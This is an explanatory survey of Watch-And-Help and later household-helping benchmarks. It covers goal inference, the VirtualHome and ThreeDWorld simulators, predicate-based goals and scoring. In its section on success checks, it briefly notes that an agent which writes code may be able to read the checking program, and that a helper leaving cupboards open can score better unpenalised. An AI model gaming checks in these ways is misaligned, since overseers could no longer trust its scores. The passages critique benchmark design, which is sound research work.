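# Watch-And-Help and the household helping benchmarks that followed it

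## What Watch-And-Help asks of a helper, and the benchmarks that followed

Watch-And-Help (WAH) tests whether an artificial agent can work out what someone is trying to get done around the house and then help them finish sooner. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Watch-And-Help*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. The test takes place in a simulated home, and in most of the experiments a program plays the person too.

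In one episode, a simulated person, the main agent (Alice in the 2020 paper), sets a table with two plates and a wine glass. The agent under test, the helper (Bob), watches this once. The simulator then moves both of them to a different apartment, where the crockery is in other places, and the main agent starts the same job again, now with the helper joining in. The helper has not been told what the job is and must infer it from the earlier scene. If it infers correctly, it can fetch a plate while the main agent is still looking for the glass; otherwise, it may carry the glass off to the dishwasher.

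### The formal problem

A WAH task consists of a goal *g*, a demonstration *D* and a new environment. The goal is a list of statements about where things should end up. The demonstration records the main agent reaching that goal alone, as a sequence of states and actions (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, … up to the last step, T). The new environment is another apartment with a randomized starting arrangement, where the main agent pursues the same goal and the helper works alongside it.

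During training, the helper sees both *g* and *D*, so a learning system can compare its guesses with the right answer. During testing it sees only *D*, so it must estimate the goal from *D* and use that estimate, along with its current view of the apartment, to choose each action. Both agents act at the same time. The main agent replans at every step from its latest observation, so it reacts to the helper's latest changes. The episode ends in success when every statement in *g* is true, or in failure after 250 steps.

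Only the goal stays the same between the two phases. The apartment changes, so the helper can't succeed by copying the main agent's movements. For example, the cupboard that held the plates in the first home may not exist in the second.

Puig and colleagues designed the data so that memorizing the training tasks would also be of limited use. The training set has 1,011 tasks, plus 5,303 demonstrations used only to train the goal-inference model. Each of the two test sets has 100 tasks, and every goal in them combines statements in a way that does not appear in the training set. Two of the seven apartments are used only in testing, as places where the helper must help. In the second test set, a single goal mixes two household activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, which never happens in training.

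A few terms recur in all the work that follows.

A *goal predicate* is one statement in the goal, with a count. For example, ON(plate, dinnertable): 2 means that two plates should end up on the dinner table. The predicate refers to a kind of object, so any two plates will do. A goal in WAH has two to eight predicates.

A *scene graph* is a symbolic description of a home. Its nodes are objects, with their properties, and its edges are spatial relations. For example, an "inside" edge connecting an apple node to a fridge node means that the apple is in the fridge. In the 2020 paper's experiments, the helper "watches" by processing one scene graph per step. The simulator can also supply images.

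*Partial observability* means that an agent sees only part of the home. In WAH, both the main agent and the helper see only what is in the same room as them and not inside a closed container, and searching takes up much of an episode. So besides being unsure what the main agent wants, the helper does not know where the objects are.

A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a desired one. Most planners in this literature are hierarchical. They first choose the next placement, such as a plate on the table, and then find the steps: walk to the plate, grab it, walk to the table, put it down.

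*Speedup* compares the number of steps the main agent needs alone with the number the pair needs together. It is the first divided by the second, minus one. If the main agent takes 150 steps alone and 100 with help, the speedup is 0.5. A helper that makes no difference scores zero, and one that gets in the way scores below zero. (The formula in the 2020 paper has L_Bob in the denominator, where the accompanying text calls for the length of the joint episode, L_Help.)

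### Why watching and helping go together

Puig and colleagues begin their paper with infants. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) placed 24 children aged 18 months in situations where an adult was having trouble with something. In one, the adult was trying to put an armful of magazines into a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. Infants opened the doors for him. In the control, he bumped into the doors in much the same way while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet, and the infants did not open them.

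Infants helped significantly more often than in the control condition in six of the ten tasks, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. In 84% of cases they acted within the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or said anything about his problem. Three young chimpanzees, given similar tasks, reliably handed over objects that a person was reaching for but did not help reliably in the other kinds of situation. Warneken and Tomasello suggested that an outstretched arm makes a person's goal easy to recognize. In their account, helping requires understanding the other's goal and being motivated to help.

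WAH keeps only the first of these requirements, because whoever builds the helper supplies its motive. In their conference slides, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) cite the infant study and say that such behaviour requires fast and accurate goal inference, as well as planning and coordination. The two phases of the test correspond to these.

Either half alone would have been a more familiar test. Puig and colleagues point to earlier research on inferring goals from actions, which mostly used toy settings such as two-dimensional grids, and to research on human–robot collaboration in which both sides shared a known goal or the goal came from a small set. A system that identifies the goal correctly may still help poorly, and a planner that is given the goal can work well without understanding the person. Watch-And-Help combines the halves, so the helper has to act on its own inference about the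 person, and a wrong inference affects the help it gives. Few tests of reasoning about other minds work this way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reviewing the field in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, complain that most existing benchmarks for such reasoning consist of static text, which is poorly suited to agents that have to interact in real time.

The parallel with the infants is loose in one respect. The infants helped an adult they were watching fail at something, whereas a WAH helper first watches a task being completed successfully in another home. Probably few households could give a new assistant that much evidence.

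Puig Fernández (2023) explains in his doctoral thesis, *VirtualHome*, that using a simulator lets people develop assistive agents safely and at scale before putting them into the real world.

### Serving a goal one does not know

The general problem is older than WAH. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Fern and colleagues, who wrote of "hidden-goal" decision processes in 2014, and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. It is now usually called an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ stands for whatever the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the assistant must choose its actions based on the history of states and actions so far. Because its reward depends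 on the true θ, the assistant has reason to find out what θ is and to be careful while it is unsure.

WAH fits this description, with *g* in place of θ and *D* as a stretch of history given to the helper before the game starts, but the person in WAH doesn't try to be understood. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) models the fuller version, in which the robot holds a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every human action. The human's best strategy depends in general on those probabilities as well as on the goal. Someone who can tell that the robot is wrong about the goal may choose an action because it will correct the robot. The scripted main agent in WAH only plans for *g*, looks at what has changed, and plans again. The helper therefore has to find the best response to a partner whose way of behaving is fixed, which is a narrower problem than finding a good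 strategy for the pair.

Some researchers doubt that a helper needs to infer a goal. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a team from Berkeley and Princeton argues that inferring intentions is difficult in complex settings. They instead train an assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens next, called empowerment, whatever the person wants. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) grant that this idea has worked in certain domains, but expect that helping without knowing the goal would often be counterproductive in real-world settings. WAH's rules allow either approach. The Help phase scores the outcome, so a helper could skip the inference and open cupboards so that the main agent can see inside.

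### The five benchmarks compared

Four later benchmarks changed the original design in different ways. They come from a fairly close circle of researchers. Tianmin Shu co-wrote the 2020 Watch-And-Help paper and all the papers that introduced the later benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Date | Simulator | Goal hidden from the helper? | Demonstration? | Can the agents talk? | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
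| Watch-And-Help (WAH) | October 2020 | VirtualHome | Yes, in testing | Yes, one | No | Speedup, alongside success rate |
| Online Watch-And-Help (O-WAH) | January 2023 | VirtualHome | Yes | No | No | Speedup |
| Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH) | July 2023 | VirtualHome | No | No | Yes, at the cost of a time step | Average steps to finish |
| ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT) | July 2023 | ThreeDWorld | No | No | Yes, at the cost of time | Transport rate |
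| Constrained Human-AI Cooperation (CHAIC) | November 2024 | ThreeDWorld | Yes, and so are the partner's physical limits | No | No | Transport rate |

Transport rate is the share of target objects that the agents deliver before time runs out. The papers behind the last three tests also report *efficiency improvement*, the gain from having a partner, divided by the larger of the two scores compared. If the main agent needs 150 steps alone and 100 with help, its speedup is 0.5 but its efficiency improvement is 0.33, so percentages from different rows of the table are not directly comparable.

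O-WAH removes the demonstration and the ample evidence it gave. The helper starts out knowing nothing about the goal and has to infer it from what the main agent does during the task. In the notation above, the trajectory so far replaces *D*, and grows by one state and one action at each step. Puig and colleagues made this version easier in one respect by letting both agents see the whole home, so only the goal is hidden. There are 661 possible goals, drawn from five types of task. Most of the earlier assistance games that Laidlaw and colleagues list had around ten, while their own Minecraft building game has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

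In *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), the helper must infer what the partner wants and also what the partner cannot do. The partner may be a child 1.2 metres tall, a wheelchair user, someone wheeling a bicycle with a child in tow, or a frail person with a sixth of normal strength. The helper works from its own camera images and cannot send messages, so it learns about a limit by seeing the partner try something and fail. This makes the test closer than WAH to the one with the infants and the cabinet.

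C-WAH and TDW-MAT belong to a different line of work from Watch-And-Help, despite C-WAH's name. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) built both for *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*. Both benchmarks give the two agents the goal at the start, so the agents do not have to infer it from a demonstration. In C-WAH the goal is a list of three to five placements in a VirtualHome apartment. In TDW-MAT it is to carry ten objects, all food or all small belongings such as pens and purses, to one spot within 3,000 frames of simulated time. The difficulty lies in dividing the work between two agents who see different parts of the home, and in deciding when a message is worth the time it takes to send. An agent still does better if it can tell which object its partner is about to fetch, but it already knows the partner's overall goal.

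These two benchmarks therefore test cooperation but not goal inference. An agent could do very well on either without being able to tell that a person it is watching is laying a table.

Researchers do not always draw this line clearly. A comparison table in the CHAIC paper marks WAH itself as involving no goal inference, but the whole first phase of WAH consists of inferring a goal. Du and colleagues may have been counting only inference during the helping, since they credit O-WAH with goal inference.

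## Choosing a simulated home: VirtualHome's symbolic states or ThreeDWorld's physics

Three of the five benchmarks, WAH, O-WAH and C-WAH, use VirtualHome, which can represent a home as a list of objects and relations. The other two, TDW-MAT and CHAIC, use ThreeDWorld, where a physics engine moves the objects and the agents usually work from camera images. The choice of simulator affects the scores because an agent that works from images has to recognize a plate before it can fetch one.

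### VirtualHome: chores as short programs

VirtualHome began as a way of writing down chores for robots. People leave out obvious steps when they describe a chore to each other. Someone who hears "watch television from the sofa" knows to sit down first, but a robot may not. Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018), who introduced the simulator in *VirtualHome*, wanted to collect every step. They asked online workers to describe everyday activities and then translate the descriptions into programs, using an interface based on Scratch, a language for teaching children to code.

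Each line of a program gives one action and the objects it involves, with a number for each object. "Watch TV" becomes "walk to television 1, switch on television 1, walk to sofa 1, sit on sofa 1, watch television 1." The repeated number shows that the television is the same one throughout.

The collection contained 2,821 programs, which averaged 11.6 steps and used 75 kinds of action. Workers who checked a sample of 100 rated 64% as complete, 28% as missing minor steps, and 8% as missing a crucial step, such as filling a glass before drinking from it.

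Puig, Ra and colleagues used six furnished homes in Unity, a game engine, to act out the programs. They animated only the 12 most common actions, such as walking, grabbing and opening. Most of the programs people had written needed other actions, so the team generated another 5,193 programs that used only those 12. The simulator gave its character complete information about the home. The animation had flaws, such as carried objects sometimes sinking slightly into the character's body.

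For Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues extended VirtualHome into VirtualHome-Social, which has seven apartments and lets several agents act at once, each with its own partial view. A person can also control one of the agents by clicking on objects and choosing actions from a menu. An action usually consists of a command and an object's number, such as "grab object 3", so the number of possible actions depends on what the agent can see. At each step, an agent has an average of 167 actions to choose from and can walk at most one metre.

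One copy of the simulator runs ten actions per second, so a full 250-step episode takes about 25 seconds. Puig and colleagues trained their learning-based helpers on ten copies in parallel. Speed matters because training can take many episodes. One helper practised grabbing objects for 100,000 episodes, then putting them in the right place for another 26,000. Puig and colleagues kept the same set of actions for O-WAH.

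### Grabbing a plate in VirtualHome

Suppose plate 12 is inside cabinet 40, which is closed. The complete scene graph has an "inside" edge from the plate to the cabinet. A helper standing in the kitchen receives a part of the graph that includes the cabinet but not the plate.

1. The helper walks to the cabinet, one metre per step.
2. It opens object 40. The cabinet's state changes from closed to open, and the plate appears in the helper's next observation.
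3. It grabs object 12. The simulator removes the "inside" edge and records that the helper is holding the plate.
4. It walks to the table and puts the plate down. The graph now has an "on" edge from object 12 to object 31, which counts towards ON(plate, dinnertable): 2.

Moving a plate in VirtualHome doesn't depend on its weight or the position of the helper's fingers. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *The ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge* that a nearby object "attaches" to the agent or moves into place as an animation. Each object also keeps the same ID number throughout an episode, so the helper never has to work out whether the plate on the counter is the one it saw earlier.

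The helpers in the 2020 paper received the true state of every object in view and no images. This was an experimental choice, as the simulator could also provide images.

### ThreeDWorld and the Transport Challenge

Gan, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) designed *ThreeDWorld* as a general-purpose simulator for research on vision, sound, physics and interaction. A Python program sends it a list of commands. The simulator carries them out, advances the physics by one frame and returns the requested data, such as images or object positions. One physics engine, PhysX, handles collisions between rigid objects, and a second, Flex, can also handle cloth, liquids and soft materials. The simulator estimates each object's mass from its volume and material, so objects can slide, topple and fall much as real ones do.

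In the Transport Challenge, Gan, Zhou and colleagues put one robot, called Magnebot, in a house of six to eight rooms. It has 1,000 steps to find six to eight objects and carry them to a particular piece of furniture, such as a bed. Magnebot has two arms with magnets at the ends, and it moves forward 0.5 metres or turns 15 degrees at a time. Its grasp fails if the arm cannot reach the object. If the robot bumps into something heavy, it may drop what it is carrying and have to find it again.

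The best of five systems delivered 52% of the objects. A system that learned by trial and error to go directly from observations to actions delivered 12%. Every robot received a *segmentation mask*, an image in which each pixel carries the correct object label, so errors in recognizing objects did not cause the low score. Another system, which had learned to explore step by step, delivered 33%. Gan, Zhou and colleagues saw it fail at grasping and collide with obstacles frequently. Systems that chose a place to explore and left the route to a planner delivered at least 50%, even when they picked the place at random from the unexplored area.

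Zhang and colleagues turned this into the two-agent TDW-MAT. They replaced the robot with a humanoid called Replicant and enlarged the images from 256 by 256 pixels to 512 by 512. Moves and turns stayed the same size, but the limit became 3,000 frames, with each action taking several frames.

An agent can carry two objects, one in each hand. A container holds three, so an agent with a full container in one hand and an object in the other can deliver four objects at once. But the agent must first find a container, then hold it in one hand while filling it with the other, and it loses the container on delivery. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on how many targets are left and how far away they are.

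### Grabbing a plate in ThreeDWorld

Plates are among the containers in TDW-MAT's food task, so the same act is possible there. CoELA, the language-model agent that Zhang and colleagues built, does it like this:

1. The agent receives a colour image and a depth image, which gives the distance to each visible point.
2. A neural network called Mask R-CNN finds the plate in the colour image, outlines it and labels it.
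3. Using the depth image and its own position, the agent calculates where each pixel lies in the room. It then flattens the result into a *semantic map*, a floor plan made of squares 12.5 centimetres wide. Each square records what kind of thing is there, whether something blocks the way and whether the agent has explored it.
4. Once the agent has decided to fetch the plate, a path-finding program works out the shortest route on the map. The agent takes half a metre or turns 15 degrees, receives new images, updates the map and continues.
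5. When it is close enough, it grasps the plate.

An error in the second step carries through to the rest. If the network misses the plate, the map will not include it and the agent will not plan to fetch it. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 53,000 images from the training homes, for which the simulator supplied the correct outlines. In the test homes, the network scored 81.4% on mean average precision, a standard measure of detection that counts an outline only if it overlaps sufficiently with the true one.

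Grasping in TDW-MAT is less physical than ThreeDWorld's reputation suggests. The Magnebot had to reach its target physically, but the Replicant, the humanoid that replaced it, picks things up in much the way that Gan, Zhou and colleagues had criticized in VirtualHome. According to ThreeDWorld's documentation, the Replicant's *Grasp* command is a "non-physics" action that fails only if the hand is already holding something, and the grasped object then follows the hand. TDW-MAT is therefore a better test of perception and navigation than of object handling.

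### What it costs to work from images

Zhang and colleagues ran the same agents with two kinds of input in each of their benchmarks. In TDW-MAT, the easier condition replaced the neural network's labels with true ones. In C-WAH, it replaced images with a symbolic list of everything in the room except what was inside closed containers.

| Benchmark and team | Easier input | Images |
|---|---|---|
| TDW-MAT, one rule-based agent | 0.50 of targets | 0.43 of targets |
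| TDW-MAT, two rule-based agents | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| TDW-MAT, two CoELA agents | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| C-WAH, one planner | 111 steps | 141 steps |
| C-WAH, two planners | 75 steps | 103 steps |
| C-WAH, two CoELA agents | 57 steps | 92 steps |

Each TDW-MAT episode has ten targets, and recognition errors reduced the single agent's total by less than one object and each pair's by about one and a half. Most of the loss came from the task with small belongings, where the CoELA pair fell from 0.83 to 0.61 and the single agent from 0.49 to 0.36. On the food task, the pair fell only from 0.87 to 0.82 and the single agent from 0.52 to 0.49. The two tasks are about equally hard with perfect labels, so the most likely explanation is that the network often missed the smaller objects.

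Whether agents work from images or true labels can change which system looks better. On the belongings task, a version of CoELA that ran on a fine-tuned open model, Llama 2, beat the GPT-4 version 0.66 to 0.61 when both worked from images, but lost 0.81 to 0.83 when both had true labels. These small differences come from a single run on a test set of only 24 episodes, so they don't establish that either model is better. But someone who saw only the image-based scores might credit the open model with better planning.

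The C-WAH comparison is harder to interpret because every team in the table needed 28 to 35 more steps with images, a proportionally larger increase for teams with shorter episodes. By WAH's speedup measure, the benefit of two CoELA agents over one planner drops from 0.95 to 0.53 with images.

Zhang and colleagues list true object labels among the things that C-WAH supplies in its visual mode. If the agents used these labels, recognition errors can't explain most of the extra steps here. The narrower view is one possible cause. An agent with symbolic input learns about the whole room as soon as it walks in, while an agent with visual input sees 60 degrees at a time and turns 30 degrees per step. The lone planner may have spent most of its 30 extra steps looking around.

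Rendering images also slows ThreeDWorld down. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, Gan, Schwartz and colleagues measured 850 frames per second when it returned only object data, 380 with low-quality images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 168 with high-quality ones.

### What each simulator hides

There is a good case for using VirtualHome's symbolic states to test whether a helper understands someone's goal. If the helper knows exactly which objects the person moved and still infers the wrong goal, its inference is at fault. In TDW-MAT or CHAIC, a low transport rate could also mean that the helper overlooked a purse or took too long to get around the furniture. Researchers can separate these causes only by rerunning the test with true labels, as Zhang and colleagues did.

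However, a good symbolic score leaves out much of what would be difficult for a household robot. A helper in VirtualHome can't drop a glass or mistake a bowl for a plate. Every action, whether grabbing a fork or walking a metre, also takes one step, so a speedup in steps may not match the speedup in minutes. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025), a position paper, describes WAH as an effective demonstration of collaboration in a simulated home, but cites a critical need for interfaces that would let such agents act in the physical world.

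In 2020, Gan, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that ThreeDWorld could not yet adequately support robotic simulation, and that only a few of its objects had working parts such as doors or drawers. This may be one reason why the Transport Challenge and TDW-MAT consist of carrying things to a single place, the bed, while the tasks in WAH involve fridges and dishwashers. Although ThreeDWorld is the more realistic simulator, its tasks are simpler and give a helper less to infer about what a person wants, which makes them less suited to a benchmark on that subject.

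The two simulators have since become more alike. ThreeDWorld gained its humanoids, and VirtualHome's release notes for version 2.3.0 list improved physics, 50 more environments and automatically generated homes. These changes make VirtualHome more useful for new work, but a score from the current version may not be comparable with one from 2020.

VirtualHome does not appear to be abandoned. AIST, a Japanese research institute, maintains an extended version with more actions and last updated it in January 2025. AgentIndex, a software directory, listed the original as active in 2026, though automatic listings are weak evidence. ThreeDWorld's release notes show a series of small updates, up to version 1.12, that leave existing programs working. Researchers also still discuss Watch-And-Help, which Liu and colleagues described around the start of 2026 as an important benchmark for practical reasoning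 about other minds.

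## Writing down what the person wants as object placements, and what that leaves out

VirtualHome's scene graph makes goals easy to write down. A Watch-And-Help goal is a list of relations that should appear in the graph, such as two plates on the dinner table. Someone laying a table usually cares about more than these placements, but an episode counts as a full success once the list is complete, even if the helper has left every cupboard open and spare forks all over the worktop.

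### Five activities and thirty predicates

Puig and colleagues wrote 30 kinds of goal predicate and grouped them into five household activities. In the training tasks, all the predicates in a goal come from one activity.

| Activity | What the predicates can require | Kinds of predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a dinner table | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses on the dinner table | 4 |
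| Put groceries away | Cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice and wine in the fridge | 7 |
| Prepare a meal | A coffee pot and any of the same seven foods and drinks on the dinner table | 8 |
| Wash dishes | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses in the dishwasher | 4 |
| Read a book | Alice holding a book and sitting on the sofa, with cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice and wine on the coffee table | 7 |

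These predicates involve only 13 kinds of movable object, because most objects belong to more than one activity. Someone who picks up a wine glass may be laying the table or loading the dishwasher, and someone who picks up an apple may be taking it to the fridge, the dinner table or the coffee table. To tell the activities apart, a helper usually has to see where an object ends up or what else the person collects.

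According to Puig and colleagues, the choice of object classes reflects people's different preferences, such as whether they put out water glasses or wine glasses. This is a narrow idea of preference, because nobody in WAH prefers one particular mug to another.

The activity names also suggest more than the predicates require. "Wash dishes" is complete once the dishes are in the dishwasher, even if nobody switches it on. "Prepare a meal" involves no cooking, and putting a pudding and two bottles of wine on the table could satisfy it.

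The two test sets test whether a helper can handle new combinations of these predicates. Each goal in the first set involves a single activity, as in training, while each goal in the second combines two. Puig and colleagues ran every test task five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

WAH uses the same 30 predicates throughout, so it never tests whether a helper can understand a goal outside that set, such as taking a towel to the bathroom.

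### How Online Watch-And-Help reaches 661 goals

For O-WAH, Puig and colleagues rewrote the activities as templates, which makes it possible to count the goals exactly.

In the dishwasher task, the main agent loads between three and seven objects, chosen from forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses. Only the number of each kind matters. A goal is therefore a way of dividing N objects among four kinds, where some kinds may get none. The number of ways to do this is

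C(N + 3, 3) = (N + 3)(N + 2)(N + 1) / 6.

This gives 20 goals for three objects, 35 for four, 56 for five, 84 for six and 120 for seven, or 315 in all. The fridge task follows the same pattern with salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings, which adds another 315.

The other three tasks are much smaller:

- Setting a table means laying one, two or three places, with water glasses or wine glasses, on the kitchen table or the coffee table. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 goals.
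- Preparing a meal means putting out one, two or three each of salmon, apples and either cupcakes or puddings, on the kitchen table, the coffee table or the stove. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18.
- Getting snacks always means putting a remote control, a condiment and some chips on the coffee table, so there is only one goal.

The total is 315 + 315 + 12 + 18 + 1 = 661.

This number overstates O-WAH's variety. The dishwasher and the fridge account for 630 of the goals, or 95%, and within each of these tasks the goals differ only in how many of each object the person wants. If the helper sees one fork go into the dishwasher, 205 goals still fit, but they all have the same destination and involve the same four kinds of object. The helper already knows roughly what the person is doing, and its main risk is fetching too many plates.

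Every O-WAH goal is also a pure placement goal. The two predicates about Alice holding a book and sitting on the sofa are gone.

### Which chores people would hand over

WAH's designers chose its five activities themselves. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked the public instead. They took household activities from time-use surveys, which record how people spend their days, and from the how-to website WikiHow. They then recruited 1,461 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do each activity for them. Each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings.

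Average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with an overall mean of 5.16. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored near the top, and games near the bottom. Li and colleagues built their benchmark from the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from an earlier version.

These results count against a goal language made only of placements. The list in the survey included about 200 cleaning activities, and no arrangement of objects describes a clean floor. The BEHAVIOR-1K simulator therefore also tracks conditions such as dirt, wetness and temperature, and a goal can require food to be cooked as well as on a plate. The closest task to cleaning in WAH is loading the dishwasher.

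The survey is less informative about helping, however, because participants were asked about a robot taking over an activity. Someone who would gladly let a robot clean the bathroom floor may not want one helping them cook. Before the survey, Li and colleagues also removed activities that their simulator or goal language could not handle, including anything that involved other people. They removed reading a book, so the survey doesn't cover one of WAH's five activities. About 93% of the participants reported no disability, and Li and colleagues suggest future surveys of disabled and elderly people, who might gain most from household robots.

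A ranking also doesn't show why people want help with a chore. *Why Automate This?* (2025) combines the survey with data on time use and well-being to investigate whether people want to be rid of chores because they take a long time or because they are unpleasant. The reason matters for a helper, since saving time is worth much less to someone who enjoys the task.

### The case for predicates

Predicates are useful in a benchmark because a program can check them exactly and get the same answer every time, without a human judge. They accept any sensible solution; for example, a plate can go anywhere on the table. They also give goal inference a correct answer, so researchers can measure errors in understanding the goal separately from errors in helping.

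New tasks are also easy to create. The code that Puig and colleagues released includes a script that generates tasks from the name of an activity and the number of tasks wanted per apartment. The script also supports watching television, an activity that is not in the paper. Writing predicates does not require a programmer either. Li and colleagues had crowdworkers define the BEHAVIOR-1K activities in BDDL, a logical language designed for laypeople. *WatchAct*, a benchmark in which a robot has to act on what it has seen a person do, also stores its task definitions as BDDL files.

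A check can be exact and still test the wrong conditions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that act in the physical world, cites an audit that found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations in seven benchmarks, including success checks that were too lenient. It also cites an analysis by Chu and colleagues of 413 failed episodes of one strong agent. In 79 of them, the agent failed to meet a condition that its instructions did not mention, and in 19 the check contradicted the instructions. Almost a quarter of the apparent failures were therefore at least partly due to the test. The review adds that an agent that writes code may be able to read the checking program.

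WAH avoids the mismatch between instructions and checks because Alice, the simulated person, plans directly from the predicates. She wants exactly what is on the list, so it leaves out nothing that matters to her. Even in the experiments with real people, Puig and colleagues showed participants the exact goal. The problem arises when someone treats a high score as evidence about helping people who have other wishes.

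Partial credit can also hide failures to finish a task. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports results on 100 household tasks, scored both by how many goal conditions the agent met and by whether it finished the whole task. On 34 tasks the score for goal conditions was at least 0.8 out of 1, but on five of those the agent completed the whole task in 40% of attempts or fewer. WAH's rule that every predicate must hold is safer because a partly finished task, such as a table set without forks, may not be very useful to the person.

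### What the final state does not show

WAH's goal predicates don't cover whether cupboard doors are left open, for example. Puig and colleagues programmed the main agent to close a container once it has taken out or put in everything it needs, or has found nothing relevant inside. They found that this made its behaviour more like a person's. But a helper that leaves every cupboard open isn't penalised, and it saves the steps that closing them would take. It may even score better, because the main agent can see into the open cupboards. According to Puig and colleagues, this is the main reason a helper that acts at random can sometimes speed up the task.

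WAH's goals don't specify the order of events either. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a Meta benchmark with 100,000 household tasks for a robot and a person, lists WAH's tasks as constraint-free, meaning either agent can do any part in any way. Many of PARTNR's own tasks have constraints. In one, the pair must take the candles off the dining table before bringing the plates. In another, they must put books next to each other on a shelf.

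To check such tasks, Chang and colleagues use the complete sequence of states as well as the last one. Take the instruction to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and carry them to the dining table. The checking program has three parts:

1. A list of propositions: two cups are in the kitchen, two cups are full, and two cups are on the table.
2. Constraints on how the agents satisfy the propositions. They must do so in the right order and use the same cups throughout, and the cups need not still be in the kitchen at the end.
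3. Where necessary, rules about when to check a proposition. For example, the program checks whether two plants are next to each other only once both are on the shelf.

A WAH predicate for cups on a table would accept any two cups, including empty ones that had never been near the kitchen.

These richer goals leave much more room for mistakes than a WAH predicate does. Chang and colleagues had a language model write the checking programs and found a high error rate, particularly in the propositions and the rules about order. They corrected 1,000 programs by hand, then had the model adapt them to other homes.

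Even when a benchmark records events, someone still has to decide which ones matter. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), a test of robot manipulation, combines final conditions with a history of what happened. One of its tasks requires the robot to inspect drawers in a particular order before putting butter in place, but makes closing the drawer at the end optional.

Only two WAH predicates depend on who does what. HOLD(Alice, book) is true only when Alice is holding the book, and SIT(Alice, sofa) only when she is on the sofa. The helper can bring her the book, but the episode can't end while the helper is still holding it. For the other predicates, it doesn't matter who puts an object in place. A real host, though, might be happy for someone else to carry the plates but want to arrange the table personally.

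The score also leaves out damage and clutter. NOPA, the helper that Puig and colleagues built for O-WAH, penalises disturbing the home when planning, but the benchmark does not measure disturbance. BEHAVIOR-1K measures how far the robot's movements displace objects. In a rubbish-collecting activity, one learning system displaced objects by an average of 12.3 metres, and a version that could also use its last three observations displaced them by 10.8 metres. A third system scored a perfect zero, but only because it failed to do the task at all, so such a measure is useful only alongside a measure of success.

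In the laboratory tasks of *EmbodiedLab* (2026), an agent succeeds only if it has also undone every change that the objective did not call for. In a WAH apartment, a similar rule would make the helper close the cupboards and return any forks that nobody needed. This could be a small addition, since the simulator already records the state of every object.

Neatness is harder to reduce to rules. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) uses 15 activities from BEHAVIOR-1K, including tidying and packing, and scores them in two ways. People rate an image of the final scene from 0 to 10 against a given set of preferences, and a program adds up weighted features that represent the same preferences. Human raters can notice a crooked row of books that would still satisfy a predicate. But researchers need raters for every new helper, and the raters may disagree.

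### Where a particular person keeps things

Two well-known projects went further than WAH on where things belong. In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) had a simulated robot tidy a house without telling it which objects were out of place. To define "tidy", they asked 372 people where in a given room a given object would be before and after tidying. They collected ten answers for each pair of object type and room type. A place counts as correct if more than half of the answers put the object there in a tidy house.

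The annotators agreed fairly well on tools, stationery and sports equipment, which tend to have a usual place. They agreed less about fruit, packaged food and medicines. Many of WAH's goals involve food, so common sense alone would be a poor guide to them. It therefore makes sense that the helper in WAH watches what one particular person does.

Kant and colleagues also report a softer score, the share of people who agree with each placement. It gives a robot partial credit for putting the bread in the second most popular place. But it still measures agreement with a crowd, and a household may have good reasons to keep its medicines where few other people would.

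In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) describe such averaged preferences as generic and try to learn one person's preferences instead. The person gives a few examples: yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarizes these as the rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, then applies the rule to new objects.

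The TidyBot benchmark has 96 scenarios, with 672 example placements and another 672 to predict. The results for the objects that were not among the examples were as follows:

| Information given to the language model | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| No examples, only common sense | 45.6% |
| The person's examples | 78.5% |
| The person's examples, which the model first summarizes as a rule | 91.2% |
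| A rule written by a human | 97.5% |

A few examples doubled the accuracy. Part of this gap comes from the benchmark, which deliberately includes varied ways of sorting, such as putting shirts on the sofa and all other clothes in the closet. Common sense would probably do better in homes with more ordinary habits. Wu and colleagues also tested a real robot, which put away 85% of the objects correctly over 24 runs.

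In a survey, 40 people from the researchers' own institutions judged which placements better matched a set of examples they had been given. They preferred TidyBot's placements in 46.9% of comparisons and those of the strongest alternative in 19.1%. This confirms that the system follows examples well, but it doesn't show whether people would be happy living with the placements.

TidyBot tests whether a helper can extend a person's habits to a new kind of object. WAH does not test this, because the goal in the second home is the same as in the demonstration. A WAH helper that had seen Alice put wine glasses on the table would not have to work out where she would want the champagne glasses.

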